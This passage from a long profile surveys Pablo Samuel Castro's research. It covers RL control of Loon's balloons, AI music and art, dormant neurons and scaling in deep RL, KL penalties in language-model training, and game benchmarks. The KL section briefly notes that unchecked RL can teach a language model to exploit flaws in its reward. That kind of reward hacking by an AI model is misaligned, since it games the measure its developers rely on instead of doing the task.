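Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that deep RL is unstable on almost any fixed set of data. This conjecture goes further than their evidence. They ran most of their detailed tests on four games, using ordinary agents rather than methods designed for fixed data, and they said strong constraints on learning could help. Earlier work had also trained agents successfully on fixed Atari data, using a full record of 200 million steps instead of the most recent million. In the tandem experiment, more data delayed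 the passive agent's decline but mostly did not prevent it.

### Steering Loon's balloons

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access in places with poor connections. The balloons couldn't propel themselves sideways, so to stay near a location they had to rise or sink into a wind blowing the right way. They could measure the wind only where they were and relied on forecasts for other heights. They also had limited battery power at night.

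Castro worked on an RL controller for these balloons with Bellemare, Moitra, Marlos Machado, Ziyu Wang, Salvatore Candido, Jun Gong and Sameera Ponda. They published the results in *Nature* in 2020. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so their order doesn't show how much Castro contributed.

The controller learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. To prepare it for forecast errors, the researchers added random variations to the historical winds in the simulation. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes a test on real balloons in July 2019. One balloon flew over Peru with the new controller while another flew nearby with StationSeeker, the system Loon's engineers had refined over many years. The balloon with the new controller stayed closer to its target, but this was only one pair of flights.

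The main test lasted 39 days over the Pacific, and several balloons flew for nearly 3,000 hours under RL control. The goal was to stay within 50 kilometres of a fixed point. The new controller, Perciatelli44, kept its balloons in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the centre and overshoot, while Perciatelli44 moved less and could plan ahead, sometimes staying in range longer by keeping to the edge of the area. The team made the comparison demanding by choosing a location where StationSeeker already worked very well. Loon then adopted the RL system for normal operations.

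Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and an author of the study, so he was not a neutral judge. But Scott Osprey, an outside expert and atmospheric scientist at Oxford, also considered the result a big advance for RL in the real world. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, Osprey cautioned that the method might not work as well elsewhere. Near the equator, winds at different heights can blow in opposite directions for months, which lets a balloon return after drifting off. Unusual disturbances from higher latitudes probably also helped during the test.

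Alphabet announced Loon's closure in January 2021, less than two months after the study came out. Teller (2021) wrote in *Loons Final Flight* that Loon was closing because the path to a viable business had proved much longer and riskier than hoped. He listed precise navigation among the company's technical achievements.

In *The Balloon Learning Environment*, Greaves and Castro (2022) released a free simulator with realistic artificial winds, along with both Perciatelli44 and StationSeeker. Other researchers can try to beat these controllers in simulation, but they no longer have Loon's fleet for real flight tests.

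### Music, images and film

Castro also applied machine learning to creative work, especially music. In 2017 he and his colleague Hugo Larochelle worked with the Canadian songwriter David Usher to rewrite Usher's song "Sparkle and Shine" using lines from a neural network trained on lyrics. The result needed more human editing than they wanted.

In *Combining Learned Lyrical Structures and Vocabulary for Improved Lyric Generation* (2018), Castro and Maria Attarian tried to improve on this with two language models. One learned the grammatical patterns of song lyrics, and the other learned to fill in such patterns with words from 16 classic books. A model trained only on lyrics repeated the previous line an average of 2.2 times per five-line verse, compared with 0.4 times for the combined system. The combined system's lines were more varied but did not always make sense, as in "i am sitting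 in the corner of the mantelpiece". Castro and Attarian listed consistent meaning as an unsolved problem, and their measurements did not include songwriters' opinions.

Castro built another system to improvise music with him live. It can keep the rhythm that a musician plays but replace the notes with ones generated by a model. He wanted to push expert players out of their habits, and said his own often frustrated him.

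His *GANterpretations* (2020) turns sound into video. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which creates a different image for each point in an abstract space, with similar images at nearby points. The changing frequencies in a recording determine a path through that space, and the images along the path become the frames of the video.

He had a smaller part in *Agence*, an interactive film by Pietro Gagliano, whose studio, Transitional Forms, made it with the National Film Board of Canada. It premiered at the Venice film festival in 2020. Viewers watch a group of small creatures, which they can leave in peace or disturb, and can choose to have RL control some or all of them. Castro and Kory Mathewson were the film's RL advisers. Castro says he helped the team train creatures that were both capable and interesting to watch, and calls the project's meetings "quite likely the most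 fun" of his week.

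## What does he work on now?

Much of Castro's research since 2023 concerns a problem in deep RL: neural networks often learn worse as training goes on, and making them larger can also hurt performance. In most other areas of machine learning, larger networks tend to do better. A commonly suspected cause is non-stationarity, meaning that an RL agent's data and learning targets keep changing while it learns. In the commuting example, the driver's estimate for the avenue depends partly on the estimate for the bridge, so whenever the bridge estimate changes, the target for the avenue changes too. Since 2025 Castro has also published on RL for language models.

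### Dormant neurons

Each neuron in a network combines the numbers it receives and outputs another number, its activation. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues found that a growing share of neurons in many RL agents output almost nothing. Ghada Sokar did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind, with Castro and Utku Evci as advisers.

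A neuron's score is the average size of its activation divided by the average for its layer. The neuron is dormant if this score is at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose a layer has four neurons, with average activation sizes of 4, 2.4, 1.56 and 0.04. The layer's average is 2, so the last neuron scores 0.02. It is dormant at a threshold of 0.025, but not at the strictest threshold, 0.

In DQN agents playing Atari games, the share of dormant neurons started low and rose steadily during training. It rose faster when the agent updated its network more often per step of play. To find the cause, the researchers trained an image classifier. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time the researchers reshuffled them during training. RL agents learning from a fixed set of data still developed dormant neurons, unless the researchers also fixed the learning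 targets. This suggests that moving targets, more than changing data, are the main cause.

Neurons that went dormant mostly stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect the agent's score. But dormant neurons harm the network's ability to learn. A network with many of them was worse than a fresh one at learning to copy a strong agent, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

The remedy, ReDo, periodically finds the dormant neurons, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The neurons can respond to inputs again, but they don't affect the network's output until training changes their outgoing weights. On 17 Atari games, plain DQN collapsed when it made up to eight times the usual number of updates, while DQN with ReDo improved. ReDo also beat an earlier method that resets a whole layer. Resetting random neurons instead of dormant ones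 ruined performance, which is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters. These runs lasted 10 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, so they provide little evidence about very long training.

### Why bigger networks fail

Doubling or quadrupling the width of DQN's network helped only slightly and left the share of dormant neurons about the same. In *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024), Johan Obando-Ceron, Sokar, Castro and others instead tried a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains several smaller networks (experts) and a router that controls how much of each input goes to each one. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues cite that work in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) as evidence that simply adding parameters can harm an RL agent, but that a suitable architecture can make them useful.

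*Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Roger Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron, Castro and others, examines gradients, the signals that show how to change each weight. They pass backwards through the network's layers and can become too weak or erratic on the way. According to the abstract on Mila's site, deep and wide networks fail because non-stationarity combines with bad gradients caused by poor architecture. One of the paper's fixes adds shortcuts that let signals skip layers. Another replaces the usual optimizer, the rule for updating weights, with one that also estimates the curvature of the loss.

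In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) focus instead on the representation, the list of numbers a network uses to describe a state. They want those numbers to vary equally in every direction (isotropic) and to follow a bell curve (Gaussian), so that extreme values are rare.

Their argument treats the network's last layer as chasing a moving target. In a direction where the representation has variance λ, the error e changes at the rate:

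de/dt = −2λe − v/λ

Here v measures how fast the targets shift. The first term shrinks the error and the second can increase it. If v is constant, the error settles at v/(2λ²). Suppose two directions have a total variance of 2 and the same v. With an even split, λ is 1 and the error settles at 0.5v in both. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the error is only about 0.14v in the first direction but 50v in the second. An even spread therefore avoids very large errors, though some error remains while the targets keep shifting. The analysis assumes that the variances stay fixed and that the last layer is linear.

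To get this shape, the researchers project the representations onto a few random directions during training and add a penalty for how far the values along each one depart from a bell curve. This improved the performance of PQN, a recent value-based agent, on 51 of 57 Atari games, measured by the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score. The median improvement was 138% and the mean was 889%. The median is the better guide, since very large gains on some games must have raised the mean. Gains were smaller with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

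These papers differ on what to fix. ReDo repairs individual neurons, the 2025 paper's method repairs the gradients, and the 2026 paper's method changes the shape of the representation. Saheb Pasand and colleagues tested their explanation against the one based on gradients. They found that the 2025 paper's optimizer made representations more isotropic and Gaussian even without the penalty. Adding the penalty to an ordinary optimizer significantly narrowed the performance gap between the two optimizers. This suggests that the 2025 paper's optimizer works partly by improving the representation. But the gap did not close, so better gradients may still help in some other way.

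The PPO results give the representation account more support, because the gradient fixes did not reliably help there and sometimes hurt, while the penalty helped. The penalty also reduced dormant neurons in PQN, so dormancy may be a symptom of a badly shaped representation. Castro, Obando-Ceron and Aaron Courville co-wrote both papers, so they are revising their own explanation.

### Learning many tasks at once

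Multitask RL trains one agent on several tasks. Researchers had designed special architectures for sharing knowledge between tasks, but these often had more parameters than the simple networks they outperformed. McLean and colleagues asked whether the extra parameters alone explained the gains.

They used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a door or pressing a button on a coffee machine. They widened a plain three-layer network until it had about as many parameters as each of three special designs, then trained every version on 10 tasks and on 50, with 10 runs each. The plain network matched or beat the special designs.

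In this comparison, the team left out extra training techniques that came with two of the designs, to isolate the architecture. Their version of MOORE, the strongest design, scored 83.2% on the 10 tasks, below its published 88.7%. The results therefore support the claim about architecture better than any claim that the plain network beats the complete published methods.

The agent had two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. Shrinking the actor made little difference, while shrinking the critic hurt performance substantially. A critic has to estimate values for every task, which may be why it needs more capacity.

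The number of tasks also affected dormancy. With 10 tasks, the largest network had the highest share of dormant neurons, but with 50 tasks even large networks had almost none. Varied tasks may keep more of the network in use. Still, Meta-World's tasks are short and similar, and agents receive exact object positions instead of images, so the result may not carry over to benchmarks like Atari.

The paper won an outstanding paper award for scientific understanding at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference in Edmonton. Reginald McLean told the podcast TalkRL that researchers training on a single task might get a similar benefit by giving the agent more things to predict.

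A later paper on Castro's Mila page, *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives that kind of prediction a larger role. Its agent learns representations by predicting what will happen next, but does not use the predictions to plan. It outperformed a recent method built around a learned model of the world, with less computation. Larger networks helped here too, but removing the predictive training hurt performance badly.

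### The KL penalty in language models

In RL for language models, the model writes an answer to, say, a maths problem, a program checks it, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Unchecked, this can erode the model's other abilities or teach it to exploit flaws in the reward. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training:

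objective = average reward − β × KL

β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over the trained model's answers, where p is the probability of an answer under the trained model and q is its probability under the reference model. Suppose there are two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then KL = 0.6 × log(1.2) + 0.4 × log(0.8) ≈ 0.020.

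Real models have too many possible answers to calculate KL exactly, so developers estimate it from samples. One estimator, K1, is log(p/q), which is 0.18 for the first answer and −0.22 for the second. Another, K3, is q/p − 1 − log(q/p), which gives 0.016 and 0.027. Both average 0.020, but K3 varies much less from sample to sample.

Training, however, depends on the penalty's slope, or how the penalty changes as the model changes. In the example, the true slope is 0.405 as the first answer's probability rises. The slope developers get depends on whether they put the estimate in the reward or in the loss that training minimizes. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations in real training runs. The table shows their results beside the slopes for the two-answer example.

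| Estimator and position | Average slope in the example | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.405 | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | −0.011 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.417 | Stable, with lower scores |

A slope of zero adds noise but no penalty on average. The negative slope is worse because it pushes the model further from the reference.

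The researchers trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on maths problems. They compared K1 in the reward with K3 in the loss, which the widely used training method GRPO popularized. With K1 in the reward and β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on maths tests and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms. Llama's gains were 16% on maths and 4% on science. The results fairly consistently support K1 in the reward, but it's unclear whether it helps more on familiar or unfamiliar subjects. Both models are small and were already old when the study appeared in December 2025, so larger models could behave differently.

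### Agentick and GlyphBench

Two benchmarks from 2026 connect this work to Castro's long use of games. *Agentick* (Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth, 2026) uses 37 kinds of grid puzzle to compare language models with agents trained by RL. The puzzles cover navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalization and dealing with other agents. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a hand-written reference program. If random play earns 2 points and the program earns 10, an agent with 6 points scores 0.5.

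The first version, from May 2026, covered 27 agent configurations and over 90,000 episodes. GPT-5 mini led with 0.309. A revision raised the totals to 31 configurations and 108,550 episodes, and a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, led with 0.447 after training on 250,000 examples from the reference programs. The two models' scores are not directly comparable because GPT-5 mini had no training on the puzzles. GPT-5 mini still led on generalization, while PPO led on tasks with other agents.

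How researchers prompted a model made a large difference to its score. Before its extra training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when it had to answer at once and 0.228 when it could reason first. After training, the two scores were almost equal. The other commercial models in the study were economy versions from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude families. The team could not afford to test the flagship models, so the scores do not show the best that AI could do in 2026.

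*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), published in September, went further towards training. Its 303 standard tasks and 59 longer ones are all drawn as grids of text symbols with a legend. In Craftax, a survival game with nine floors, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.4% of the maximum reward with these grids, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions, over only five episodes each. With more reasoning, Sol reached 15.8%, and the stronger GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% in a single exploratory episode. One episode can't establish Astra's average, but it shows that scores much higher than Sol's are possible.

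To test whether the training helped on other kinds of problems, the team trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of the game tasks, then gave it 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a separate set of puzzles. They compared it with copies trained on maths or code.

| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Code | 58.98% |
| Maths | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The lead over maths training is 1.19 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02. The interval accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. Some of the lead may come from greater variety, because the maths set had only 100 problems while the games can generate new levels. Reasoning Gym also includes games, and results on separate maths and software tests were inconclusive. The experiment shows that games can be useful training material for reasoning, but it does not yet show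 that they are better than maths.

### Students and co-authors

Castro's university post has changed whom he works with and what he contributes. The 2023 dormant neuron paper lists Google DeepMind as his only affiliation. The multitask paper and the KL study list him under Mila and the Université de Montréal, and the paper on isotropic representations lists all three. He often appears as one of several senior advisers on work led by younger researchers.

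Two of them, Obando-Ceron and Creus Castanyer, appear repeatedly. Obando-Ceron, who wrote *Revisiting Rainbow* with Castro in 2020, led the mixture-of-experts paper and shared the lead on the isotropic representation and KL papers. Creus Castanyer led the stable-gradients paper and both benchmarks. Both researchers are at Mila, but joint papers alone don't show whether Castro supervises them. Courville and Glen Berseth, who are at Mila and the Université de Montréal, are also senior authors on several of these projects.

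Obando-Ceron also co-wrote *Freeze, Don't Clone*, another recent paper on Castro's Mila page. It studies agents that first learn from recorded data, then continue learning by acting, without access to that data. If such an agent keeps imitating its own recent behaviour, it quickly loses the variety it learned at first. Freezing the part of the network that learned from the recordings prevents this.

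The university post also gives Castro access to funding and computers. In the isotropic representation paper, he acknowledges a Discovery Grant from NSERC, the Canadian government's main funder of university science and engineering research. That project and the KL study used computers from Mila and a national academic computing service. This may be one reason so much of his language-model research uses open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough for a university group to train.
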